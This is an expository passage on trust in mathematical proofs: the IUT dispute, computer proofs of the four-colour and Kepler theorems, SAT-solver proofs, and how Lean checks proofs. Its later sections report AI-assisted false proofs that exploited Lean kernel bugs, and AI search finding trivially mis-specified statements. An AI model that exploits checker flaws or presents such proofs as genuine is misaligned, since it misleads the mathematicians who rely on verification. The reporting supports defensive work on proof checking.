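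Refereeing depends on the author and the reader sharing enough concepts to agree on what the gap in a proof is. When a referee writes "I do not see why this follows", the author may have made an error or the referee may have missed something, and the comment alone does not show which. Normally the referee can ask for more detail, consult a third expert, or try the method on an easier problem. With IUT, the extra detail comes in the same unfamiliar vocabulary. Most of the people who know the theory well learned it from Mochizuki or his colleagues, so outsiders discount their support. When others study it and remain unconvinced, Mochizuki can say that they have not understood it. The theory has also not produced a simpler result that outsiders accept and that a sceptic could use to test the method.

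Few people are willing to spend years finding out whether such a theory is correct. Mochizuki himself describes a "vicious cycle" in which nobody will study his papers seriously without some confidence that they are correct, and nobody can gain that confidence without studying them. He blames his critics for much of it. But a referee would need years to check the papers, and an author who wants others to spend that time has to give them a reason.

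Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture shows that mathematicians can come to understand a proof that is difficult and terse. The conjecture is that the three-dimensional sphere is the only finite three-dimensional space without an edge in which every loop can shrink to a point. Perelman posted three papers in 2002 and 2003, totaling fewer than 70 pages, and never sent them to a journal. They left out many details, but they used Ricci flow, a way of smoothing out the curvature of a space that Richard Hamilton had introduced in 1982 and many geometers already knew. Perelman also lectured on the proof in the United States in 2003 and answered questions. By 2006 three pairs of mathematicians had written full accounts: Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, and John Morgan and Gang Tian. Kleiner and Lott found mistakes and incomplete arguments, but Perelman's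 own methods were enough to repair them.

Perelman soon withdrew from mathematics and turned down both the Fields Medal and a million-dollar prize, but his absence hardly mattered because by then other people could explain the proof. Mochizuki has written long surveys and recorded lectures, and his colleagues have run more workshops, but nobody outside his circle has explained Corollary 3.12 in a way that persuades other specialists. After so many years, that is considerable evidence against the proof, though it does not show that the corollary is false.

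### What Lean could settle

On 31 March 2026 a research institute at Japan's ZEN University publicly launched Project LANA, which aims to check IUT in the proof assistant Lean. Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, had written a popular book on the theory, which makes it hard to suspect the project of starting out hostile. Its members had been working since 2023 and were in contact with Mochizuki. According to their interim report, published in July and summarised in ZEN Mathematics Center's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, the result just before it.

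Their difficulty is close to the one that Scholze and Stix raised. In the simplified picture, we can measure h directly in its own copy or obtain it by the method that uses only shared data, and the proof needs the two results to match. Project LANA (2026) reports that its members have not been able to reconstruct a proof that the results match. They give no verdict because they cannot yet tell whether the proof has a gap or they have not understood it. A referee can face the same difficulty, and these members face it even though they are sympathetic and have access to the author.

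Mochizuki is writing Lean code too. He regards the logic of the disputed step as simple, and he values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it without being misread. In April 2026 he divided the work into five stages, starting with the step from 3.11 to 3.12, and said that his group was still early in the first stage. The group had skeletal code, not yet ready for release, for the last part of that step, which starts from an intermediate statement he calls "3.11.5". This statement does not appear in the original papers.

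Such code might not settle the dispute, because Lean can check that B follows from A while assuming A. If the disputed comparison of sizes is hidden in "3.11.5", or in the definitions of the objects it mentions, a valid derivation of Corollary 3.12 from "3.11.5" would not resolve the dispute.

The final statement of a complete formal proof of abc, by contrast, would use only whole numbers, primes and powers, so people could quickly check that it states the conjecture correctly. If the kernel accepted the proof, mathematicians could know the theorem was true without agreeing about copies and labels. Timothy Chow, a mathematician who commented on Woit's post, thinks this would settle the main controversy at once. But the proof would show that Mochizuki was right in 2012 only if it followed his argument, and it would not by itself help anyone understand the theory.

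A failed attempt to formalize the proof in Lean would settle little, as Chow also points out. No program can show that a written proof is beyond repair, and Mochizuki could always blame the people writing the code, or Lean itself. Only a formal disproof of abc would rule out his claim, and Chow doubts that anyone believes there is one. He suggests offering several million dollars for a Lean proof of abc. If the money were spent and no proof appeared, he thinks, even non-mathematicians would eventually conclude that Mochizuki's proof doesn't work.

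*Eine neue Geometrie*, an article in the German science magazine Spektrum, found hardly any experts still willing to comment on IUT. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician at Kyoto, is organising an international research year for 2027 and 2028 on the wider field around IUT. He hopes to bring the two camps together by working on ideas that do not depend on the disputed proof.

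## What did the computer proof of the four-colour theorem and its successors change?

In 1976, Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer doing much of the checking. A patient reader can follow any step of the proof, but there are too many steps for one person to check. Mathematicians and philosophers then had to decide whether an argument that nobody can read in full still counts as a proof. Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture raises a different problem, because the specialists who doubt it cannot follow one particular step.

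### From a map to a triangulation

The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries that share a stretch of border get different colours. Each country has to be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point may have the same colour. Francis Guthrie, who had just finished his studies in London, raised the question in 1852.

We can turn a map into a graph by marking a capital in each country and joining the capitals of neighbouring countries by a road across their common border. The capitals are the graph's vertices and the roads are its edges. The graph is planar, meaning that we can draw it without any edges crossing. Colouring the map now means colouring the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. If the edges enclose a region with more than three sides, we can add an edge across it. Any colouring that works with the extra edges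 also works without them, so it is enough to prove the theorem for triangulations, in which every region is a triangle, including the one outside.

Suppose a triangulation has V vertices, E edges and F triangles. Euler's formula says that V − E + F = 2. Each triangle has three edges and each edge borders two triangles, so 3F = 2E. Putting this into Euler's formula and multiplying by 6 gives 6V − 2E = 12. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that end there, and the degrees add up to 2E because every edge has two ends. Therefore, if we take 6 minus the degree of each vertex and add up the results,

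Σ (6 − degree) = 12

A vertex of degree 6 adds 0 to this sum, and a vertex of higher degree adds a negative number. The total is positive, so at least one vertex must have degree 5 or less. In an icosahedron, for example, all 12 vertices have degree 5 and add 1 each.

### Kempe's argument

In 1879 the barrister Alfred Kempe used this fact in a proof that people accepted for eleven years. Suppose some triangulation needs five colours, and take one with as few vertices as possible. Four colours are then enough for any smaller planar graph. If the triangulation has a vertex of degree 3 or less, remove it and four-colour the rest. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so when we put it back there is a colour left for it.

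A vertex of degree 4 causes trouble only if its neighbours have four different colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in clockwise order. The red neighbour and all the vertices we can reach from it by passing only through red and blue vertices form a Kempe chain. If the chain does not include the blue neighbour, we can swap red and blue along it, which turns the red neighbour blue and frees red for the original vertex. If the chain does include the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. The green–yellow chain that starts at the green neighbour then cannot reach the yellow neighbour, so we can swap its colours and free green.

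For a vertex of degree 5, Kempe needed to swap two chains, and swapping one can break up the other. Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake in 1890.

### An unavoidable set of reducible configurations

Kempe's list of vertices of degree 5 or less is *unavoidable*, meaning that every triangulation contains at least one item on it. He also had to show that each item is *reducible*, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample, but his proof failed for degree 5. Appel and Haken kept his plan but replaced the single vertex of degree 5 with a long list of larger arrangements of vertices, called configurations.

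To find an unavoidable list, they used discharging, a method from the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch. It gives each vertex a charge of 6 minus its degree. The charges add up to 12, and moving charge between neighbours doesn't change the total, so some vertex always ends up with a positive charge. The arrangements in which that could happen make up the unavoidable list.

Appel and Haken gave a simple example in their account of the proof. By Kempe's argument, we can assume that every vertex has degree at least 5. Each vertex of degree 5 starts with a charge of 1 and sends a fifth of a unit of charge to every neighbour of degree 7 or more, so it stays positive only if one of its neighbours has degree 5 or 6. A vertex of degree 6 starts at zero and receives nothing. A vertex of degree 7 starts at −1, so it needs at least six neighbours of degree 5 to become positive, and two of those six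 must be adjacent. A vertex of degree 8 starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, and vertices of higher degree fall even further short. So every such triangulation contains either two adjacent vertices of degree 5, or a vertex of degree 5 next to one of degree 6.

If both of these pairs were reducible, the theorem would follow. Known methods do not show that they are, so Appel and Haken kept adjusting the rules until every positive charge ended up in or next to a configuration they could prove reducible. This took several hundred rules. Their first list had 1,834 configurations, and later counts are 1,482 or 1,476.

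### What the computer did

George Birkhoff found the first useful reducible configuration in 1913. It has four inner vertices of degree 5, all adjacent to each other except for one pair, and a ring of six vertices around them. To show that it is reducible, we suppose that it occurs in a smallest counterexample, remove the four inner vertices and four-colour the rest. If this colouring extends to the inner vertices, we have four-coloured the whole graph, which is a contradiction.

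Suppose instead that the ring vertices, numbered 1 to 6, are red, green, red, blue, red and green. Then the inner vertices have these options:

| Inner vertex | Its neighbours on the ring | Colours left for it |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3, 4, 5 | green, yellow |
| b | 5, 6 | blue, yellow |
| c | 2, 3 | blue, yellow |
| d | 6, 1, 2 | blue, yellow |

Vertices b, c and d all touch one another, so they need three colours, but only two are available. Thomas shows in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* how Kempe chains solve this problem. We start a red–yellow chain at ring vertex 1. If it does not reach vertex 3, we swap its colours and can then colour the inner vertices. If it does reach vertex 3, it separates vertex 2 from vertices 4 and 6. We can then swap green and blue on the chain that starts at vertex 2 without changing vertices 4 and 6, which again lets us colour the inner vertices.

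A ring of six vertices has 31 essentially different colourings, and a program must check all of them. It first marks the colourings that can be extended to the inner vertices. It then marks any others that a chain swap can always turn into a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more. If it marks every colouring, the configuration is reducible. Each extra vertex in the ring roughly triples the number of colourings, and Appel and Haken needed rings of up to 14 vertices, which have almost 200,000.

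Appel and Haken used the computer for this part and checked by hand that the list was unavoidable. As Thomas quotes them, a reader faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, 400 microfiche pages, and the results of about 1,200 hours of computer time. Few mathematicians read the papers in detail. The most thorough outside check that Thomas knew of was a master's thesis by Ulrich Schmidt, who got through about 40 per cent of the part on unavoidability in a year. The best-documented mistake in the proof is an error he found in this hand-checked part, which Appel and Haken corrected.

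### A simpler proof, and a formal one

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read Appel and Haken's proof and soon gave up. To check reducibility alone, they would have had to type descriptions of about 1,400 graphs into a computer. *The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1997) describes the proof they worked out instead, which follows the same plan but uses 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They wrote the unavoidability part in a formal language so that a program could check it within minutes. They estimated that a person could check it in a few months, though Thomas later admitted that going through all 13,000 lines would take more persistence than he and his co-authors had.

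The published article still stated two results without proof and reported that a computer had verified them. *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2014) later gave more detail about one of them and released the original programs. Two of Thomas's students had already confirmed one result each with their own programs, and a student of Bojan Mohar had confirmed both. Thomas accepted that a compiler or a machine might be faulty, but he thought it far less likely that every system would give the same wrong answer than that a person would slip while checking so many cases.

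Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research argued in *Formal Proof* that rerunning a program does not reveal its author's mistakes, which are the most common kind of error. In 2000 he used the proof assistant Coq to prove that part of the 1997 code matched a formal description of what it should do. That description might itself have been wrong, so he then formalised the whole proof, finishing in 2005.

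Gonthier wrote a program inside Coq that tests whether a configuration is reducible, and proved once that any configuration that passes the test is reducible. Coq could then run the program on each of the 633 configurations. Checking a configuration with a ring of 14 involves about 20 million cases, counting arrangements of chains as well as colourings, but its formal proof takes only a few lines. A sceptic no longer has to read the argument or the code, but does have to trust Coq's kernel, the small part that does the checking, and confirm that about 40 lines of definitions about maps and 100 lines about the real numbers match their intended meaning.

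The reducibility check needs the most computing, but Gonthier formalised it in a few months of part-time work. The theory of planar maps took him a few years because mathematicians usually rely on pictures for it, which a proof assistant cannot do. He found a new way to define a planar map without drawings, and he says that formal proof "compels us to understand why a proof works". His evidence supports this for the theory of maps, but the formal proof doesn't explain why 633 configurations are enough.

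### Tymoczko's objection

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof convinces rational people, is surveyable, and can in principle be made formal. He thought that Appel and Haken's proof was convincing but not surveyable, and described it as a traditional proof with a gap filled by a "well-thought-out experiment". He argued that accepting the result as a theorem changes the meaning of "proof" and makes part of mathematics empirical, since we believe it on evidence that certain machines are reliable. He also imagined a supercomputer reporting a proof, too long for anyone to understand, that ordinary arithmetic contradicts itself. He asked whether we would trust the computer or decide that the evidence for its reliability was not strong enough.

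In 1980 Paul Teller replied that surveyability comes in degrees and depends on the reader. A student may be unable to follow a proof that her teacher finds easy, but nobody concludes that it isn't a proof. For Teller, surveying is how people check that they have a proof, so a new way of checking does not change what a proof is.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, agreed that the proof rests partly on empirical evidence but denied that this was new. Anyone who relies on a calculation assumes that the method is sound and that whoever carried it out made no mistakes and reported the result correctly. These assumptions are empirical whether a person or a computer does the calculation.

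In 1998 Tyler Burge argued, on the contrary, that a computer proof can give a priori knowledge, meaning knowledge whose justification does not come from experience. When we reach the last page of a long proof, we rely on our memory of the first, but our reason for believing the theorem is still the proof, not the reliability of our memory. Burge thought we are similarly entitled to accept what a rational source tells us, unless we have grounds for doubt, and that a computer can be such a source. On his view, reading the output gives us access to the result but is not part of our justification for believing it.

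Burge's default trust seems too generous when applied to programs, which often contain mistakes. Mathematicians who accepted the four-colour theorem did so partly because different people had written different programs and got the same answers, which is empirical evidence. Detlefsen and Luker seem to be right about the place of such evidence in mathematics. *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* discusses an analysis by Alcolea, in which four colours "almost certainly" suffice, unless there is an error in the mathematical reasoning or in every computer that ran the program. The qualification about mathematical reasoning also applies to the classification of finite simple groups and to most other long proofs.

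Tymoczko's thought experiment is weaker than it looks. We would probably also suspect a mistake in a person's thousand-page proof that arithmetic is inconsistent, because we have such strong evidence that it is consistent.

Teller's reply is convincing as a point about the word "proof". But people read proofs to learn from them as well as to check them, and Tymoczko's criterion matters most for learning. Someone who works through Kempe's argument for degree 4 learns a method she can use elsewhere, but she would learn very little from a list of 1,476 configurations, each marked as reducible. Surveyability may therefore be a better test of whether a proof can help people understand than of whether it is a proof.

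### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. In the twentieth century László Fejes Tóth proposed a strategy for a proof and suggested using computers. Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998 with his student Samuel Ferguson. According to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), the proof consisted of a long text and three major pieces of computer code.

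Hales's approach resembles Appel and Haken's. If some arrangement were denser than the pyramid, some cluster of balls around a central ball would be too dense. The positions of the balls in such a cluster determine a planar graph, and one program listed every graph that could occur. Other programs then bounded the density of each type of cluster and showed that none was dense enough. People devised the argument that reduced infinitely many arrangements to a finite list of types, and programs checked each one.

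Hales submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, which appointed twelve referees. After several years they reported that they were 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The figure was their judgement and did not imply that they had found a fault. The journal published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared in 2006.

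Hales had already decided not to rely on referees, and in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof of the whole theorem. A team of more than twenty people finished it in August 2014, dividing the work between two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*). An ordinary processor can check the main statement in about five hours, but that statement only shows that the conjecture follows from three other claims. Those claims need much heavier calculation, and the team verified them separately.

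The formal proof removed the referees' particular doubt, because proof assistants had checked the calculations as well as the text. But it took eleven years to certify an argument whose authors had understood its strategy from the beginning, and few journals seem likely to ask for that.

### Proofs by SAT solver

One problem about square numbers has a proof in which the human part is very short. The question is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. If 3 and 4 are red, then 5 must be blue, because 3² + 4² = 5². If 12 is also blue, then 13 must be red, because 5² + 12² = 13². Ronald Graham offered 100 dollars for an answer.

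Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the positive integers cannot be coloured with two colours so that every Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) contains both. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the longer list, a number with 2,356 digits, so no computer could try them all.

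They used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a list of constraints on variables that can each be true or false. Each number gets a variable, which is true if the number is red. Each triple gives two constraints: at least one of its members is red, and at least one is blue. The numbers up to 7,825 contain 9,472 triples. The solver picks a colour for a number, derives any other colours this forces, then repeats. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a constraint that rules out the combination of choices that caused it, and undoes some of those choices. One such constraint can exclude an enormous number of colourings.

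The problem can be simplified before the search begins. If a number belongs to only one triple, we can leave that triple out and choose the number's colour at the end. Swapping red and blue everywhere makes no difference, so we can fix the colour of one number. Heule wrote rules for splitting the rest into a million smaller problems. With the standard rules, he and his co-authors expected the calculation to take about 300,000 hours of processor time. Better rules cut this to about 35,000 hours, or two days on 800 processors.

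A colouring that works is easy to check by going through the triples. If the solver reports that no colouring exists, it also writes a certificate so that people can check the result. The certificate is a long list of changes to the constraints. A separate program uses a simple mechanical test to confirm that no constraint added by the list could have turned a solvable problem into an unsolvable one. Nothing can satisfy the last constraint, so the original problem had no solution. The full certificate took up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and his colleagues published a 68-gigabyte version from which anyone can rebuild it, and checking it takes about 16,000 hours of processor time. A reader also has to confirm that the constraints describe the original question, but the program that wrote them is only 19 lines long.

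Heule and colleagues call such proofs "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. They did find one small piece of explanation. Once we fix the colour of one number, every suitable colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 the same colour, and gives 625 and 7,800 the other colour. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² = 625² + 7,800²

so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. This explains why the colouring breaks at 7,825, but not why those four numbers must have those colours. The certificate shows that no alternative works, but gives no reason that would help anyone predict the answer for three colours, or for cubes instead of squares.

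### Two recent cases

In 2024 Heule and Manfred Scheucher used a SAT solver to show that any 30 points in the plane, no three of them in a line, include six that are the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. A set of 29 points without such a hexagon was already known. Encoding this problem for a solver is difficult because the constraints have to describe the positions of points with true-or-false variables. Heule and others therefore used Lean to check the human argument that connects the constraints to the geometry.

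A new computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem establishes a stronger result. Earlier proofs found one reducible configuration near a vertex that still had positive charge after discharging. The charges add up to 12 however large the map is, so there may be only a few such vertices. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, show that reducible configurations, or short cycles that serve the same purpose, also occur in large areas where the charge is zero everywhere. The number of places where we can simplify a map therefore grows in proportion to its size, which gives a much faster way to four-colour it.

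The proof by Inoue and colleagues uses more than 8,200 configurations and must cover more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods. They designed programs that sort these into groups small enough to analyse, and the checks take a couple of hours on a 256-core machine. The proof is not formal. They say that a formal version would need an accepted formal account of C++, because a slower language could not handle the calculation. Instead they published the code and described the algorithms in enough detail for readers to verify them. They also asked Google's AI model Gemini to check the work, and warned that this did not guarantee the proof was correct. Readers are in roughly the same position as those who read the 1997 proof before Gonthier formalised it.

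### Who supplied the ideas?

*AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) argues that Appel and Haken's program only worked through a finite class of configurations that people had already identified. It describes the program as checking that each configuration could be four-coloured, which understates the task. Colouring a configuration on its own is easy, but the program had to show that a colouring of everything outside it could always be adjusted to fit. Still, Kempe had already thought of the chain swaps, and Heesch had suggested both discharging and the search for an unavoidable set of reducible configurations. Steinberger (2009), in *An unavoidable set of D-reducible configurations*, noted that every proof of the theorem up to then followed Heesch's outline. The 2026 proof also builds on that outline.

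The division of work was not always so neat. Appel and Haken said that computer experiments had helped them perfect some of the crucial ideas. Inoue and colleagues ran their program many times while building their list. Each run found neighbourhoods that contained no configuration on the list, and they looked for new configurations to cover them. With the Pythagorean triples, the solver chose most of the cases itself, in the sense that nobody decided in advance which combinations of colours to rule out.

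But people supplied the strategy in all of these proofs. They reduced each problem to a finite one and could explain, before the computer's final run, what it would check and why a successful check would prove the theorem. Gonthier's and Hales's formal proofs can fairly be described as certified with the strategy understood, the third of the four degrees of understanding. That description also fits the Pythagorean triples proof, although its strategy amounts to little more than ruling out every colouring.

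## How can a program check a proof that nobody has read?

When Gonthier formalised the four-colour theorem, people could trust Coq's kernel instead of reading the argument. Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the 2026 proofs, works the same way. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013, and mathematicians have since used it to write Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Lean's kernel can check very long proofs because it only has to determine, over and over, whether a given object has a given type.

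### Statements as types

Every expression in Lean has a type, which records what kind of thing it is. The number 3 has the type ℕ, the natural numbers. Statements are types too, and the members of a statement are its proofs. So 2 + 2 = 4 is a type with a member, while 2 + 2 = 5 is a type with none. Proving a theorem means constructing a member of the type that states it.

A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof that every number has some property is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof that n has the property. The induction for the sum of the odd numbers is a function of this kind. For n = 4, it starts from the proof for 1 and applies the step from k to k + 1 three times.

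Here is a complete theorem, adapted from Kris Yotam's wiki's *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line names the theorem and states it. Prop is the type of statements, ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The second line is the proof, a function that takes a proof h of p ∧ q and returns a proof of q ∧ p. The kernel works through it like this:

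1. h has the type p ∧ q, so it is a pair.
2. The second half, h.right, has the type q, and the first half, h.left, has the type p.
3. And.intro makes a pair out of two proofs. Given h.right and then h.left, it returns something of type q ∧ p.
4. The whole function therefore has the type p ∧ q → q ∧ p. This matches the first line, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the author had put h.left before h.right, step 3 would have given p ∧ q, and Lean would have rejected the proof because the types did not match. The check does not depend on what p and q stand for.

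The proof object for a serious theorem is far too big to write by hand, so people write tactics, which are commands that build the object for them:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first tactic assumes that p ∧ q holds and calls its proof h. The second splits the goal q ∧ p into two smaller goals, and the last two lines prove them. A more powerful tactic called grind finds the whole proof by itself. The kernel checks the proof that the tactics produce, so it matters less that tactics can be large programs with mistakes in them, or that an AI system can write very strange sequences of tactics. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts balance without knowing anything about its business.

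The kernel has two other jobs. To check whether types match, it sometimes has to calculate, for example by working out a sum or replacing a word such as "prime" with its definition. And when someone defines a new kind of object, the kernel generates a rule for proving things about every object of that kind. For the natural numbers, this rule is induction. Several of the kernel bugs reported in 2026 involved these two jobs.

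### What a reader still has to trust

Someone who accepts a Lean proof without reading it still relies on several things:

- The axioms. Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, two statements that imply each other are equal, we can treat equivalent things (such as 1/2 and 2/4) as a single object, and we can pick a member from any collection that has one.
- The kernel, which has to apply the rules of Lean's logic correctly.
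- The compiler, the software libraries and the hardware that run the kernel.
- The definitions, because a theorem about "primes" is only interesting if the formal definition describes primes.

The axioms are the easiest part to check. Logicians have proved that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory plus an assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent. Lean's #print axioms command lists every axiom a proof uses. Unfinished proofs also show up in the list, because Lean lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry" and records the gap as an additional axiom.

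A fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why people should read this list. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short piece of Lean code that gets the blue check marks the editor uses for a proved theorem. Lean can evaluate an expression from its definitions or, much faster, by running compiled code. The two methods gave different results for a program that extracts one byte from a text at an extremely distant position. The result is empty according to the definition, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together they prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction. The kernel made no mistake, because it had accepted the compiled result as a fourth axiom, which appeared in the list.

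The machine itself also fails sometimes, though less often. A bug in Lean's memory management could corrupt the kernel on computers with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and an attacker could have used it to get a false proof accepted. Older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, gave wrong answers in unusual cases. Rechecking a proof on different machines with different software guards against most such faults.

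### Bugs in the kernel

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug, a mistake that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a hostile program could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to cheat.

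Three days later Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Nobody has proved this or found a number for which it fails. Kumar's disproof skipped no steps, but it used a definition with a parameter that seemed to have no effect. When the kernel generated its rule for the new definition, it dropped the parameter without checking what had been supplied for it, and Kumar's proof supplied something meaningless. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers wrote a fix within an hour.

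More worryingly, the same file also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in Rust. Nanoda checked the spot that the official kernel missed, but a version from a week earlier had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. According to the developers' account, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Lean (2026) warned that the bug worked even against the strictest checking procedure it recommended at the time.

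In August the developers fixed several more bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, reported one that involved how the kernel remembers earlier answers (Lean, 2026). The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal sometimes fails to recognise that they are. To save time, the kernel stored its positive answers and chained them, so if A equalled B and B equalled C, it would accept that A equalled C even where a direct test would have failed. The chained answer was reasonable in itself, but the kernel could now answer the same question differently depending on what it had checked before. An OpenAI agent used this to make a rule that contradicted itself. Nanoda caught both of the agent's false proofs but missed another false proof that month, which exploited a flaw in how the official kernel recognised statements.

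According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, other proof assistants have had such bugs too, including Isabelle, which Hales's team used for part of Flyspeck.

The usual argument for using several checkers, as the Hindustan Times puts it, is that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. That was true of most of the bugs in 2026. But checkers are independent only to the extent that their authors worked independently. lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself, shared the Collatz bug because its authors had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. Someone trying to fool two checkers can also look for a separate flaw in each.

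All of these false proofs seem to have depended on constructions that no mathematician would write by accident. But an AI search that counts every accepted proof as a success can find such a construction without anyone intending it. The guide in Lean's reference manual therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attacks. It recommends that someone other than the prover write the statement, and that a tool called comparator check the proof. Comparator builds the proof in a sealed environment, exports it as plain data, and checks that data with more than one kernel.

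Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent. Kernels also have an advantage over referees, because after a bug is fixed, anyone can run the old proofs through the corrected program.

### Four questions to ask of a Lean proof

By late 2025, people on the Lean community's online forum were already tired of claimed solutions that failed when checked. Rute (2025) described a colleague who wanted files where anyone could paste such a solution and show its author that the code did not run, had changed the statement or assumed extra axioms.

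On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four tests in a post on his Xena project blog called "And the proof is checked in Lean". Nine days later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied them to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and declared all four satisfied. The tests are:

1. The formal statement is correct. Experts have to confirm that it expresses the theorem people mean, which is the statement check.
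2. The code compiles. Other people should be able to build it on their own machines. Lean and Mathlib change so often that a loose file may work on one computer and fail on another, so the author has to specify the exact versions.
3. The code proves that statement. A project can contain a perfect statement of a famous theorem and a valid proof of something else.
4. The proof is valid. It must use only the standard axioms, and several checkers should accept it, in case it exploits a bug in one of them.

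People do fail the third test, though it may look redundant. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can define a statement, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and then mistake the definition for a proof. A user can also give the name TheRiemannHypothesis to a different statement, or redefine the natural numbers so that a trivial fact looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. A program can do much of the third test by comparing the proved theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, but no program can fully do the first, because what people mean by a theorem is not written in Lean.

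### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Consider this theorem, where ∃ means "there exists" and ℝ is the type of real numbers:

```
theorem strange : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

The statement that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0 is false in ordinary mathematics, since 1/x is never 0. Lean accepts a proof of it that takes x = 0 and cites Mathlib's theorem that any number divided by zero is zero. Functions in Lean have to return a value for every input, and Mathlib's developers chose 0 for this case so that nobody has to prove that a denominator is non-zero before writing a fraction. The choice creates no contradiction. The rule that x times 1/x equals 1 has the condition x ≠ 0 in Lean, as it does in a textbook. But a mathematician who reads the statement will assume that x is not zero, and the formal version doesn't exclude zero.

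The same thing can happen with a problem that is actually hard. Suppose we want positive whole numbers a, b and c such that

a/(b + c) + b/(a + c) + c/(a + b) = 4

The smallest known solution uses numbers of about 80 digits. If the formal version only declares a, b and c as natural numbers, Lean's division rounds every fraction down to a whole number. Then a = 8, b = 1 and c = 1 is a solution, because 8/2 is 4 and 1/9 rounds down to 0. Whoever writes the formal version has to specify that the numbers are fractions, and the formula looks almost the same either way.

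Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. An AI system that takes the natural numbers to include 0 can "disprove" it at once, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and every step of the disproof would be correct. People who heard that Fermat's Last Theorem was false would look for a mistake, but they would be less suspicious of an equally trivial proof of an obscure conjecture. Search programs also tend to find these errors, because an accidental loophole is usually the shortest route to an accepted proof.

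For famous results, Mathlib contains formal statements that its maintainers have already compared with the mathematical originals. For other results, the Lean community asks that an expert confirm the statement. This is manageable for one theorem but a burden for a release as large as OpenAI's in October.

### The objection that somebody still has to read something

Arguably, a proof checker still requires trust, but in the person who reads the statement rather than the person who reads the proof. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI evaluation in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. They argue that formal verification helps, but people still have to understand how the tools behave and confirm that they have specified the problem properly.

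*Asking the Right Question* (2026) accepts that a wrong statement with a valid proof is "worse than no proof at all", but argues that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof. This is convincing for Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof runs to hundreds of pages, but the statement fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Thousands of people can read that line, which is a far easier job than Hales's referees had, and somebody will probably notice if it contains a mistake.

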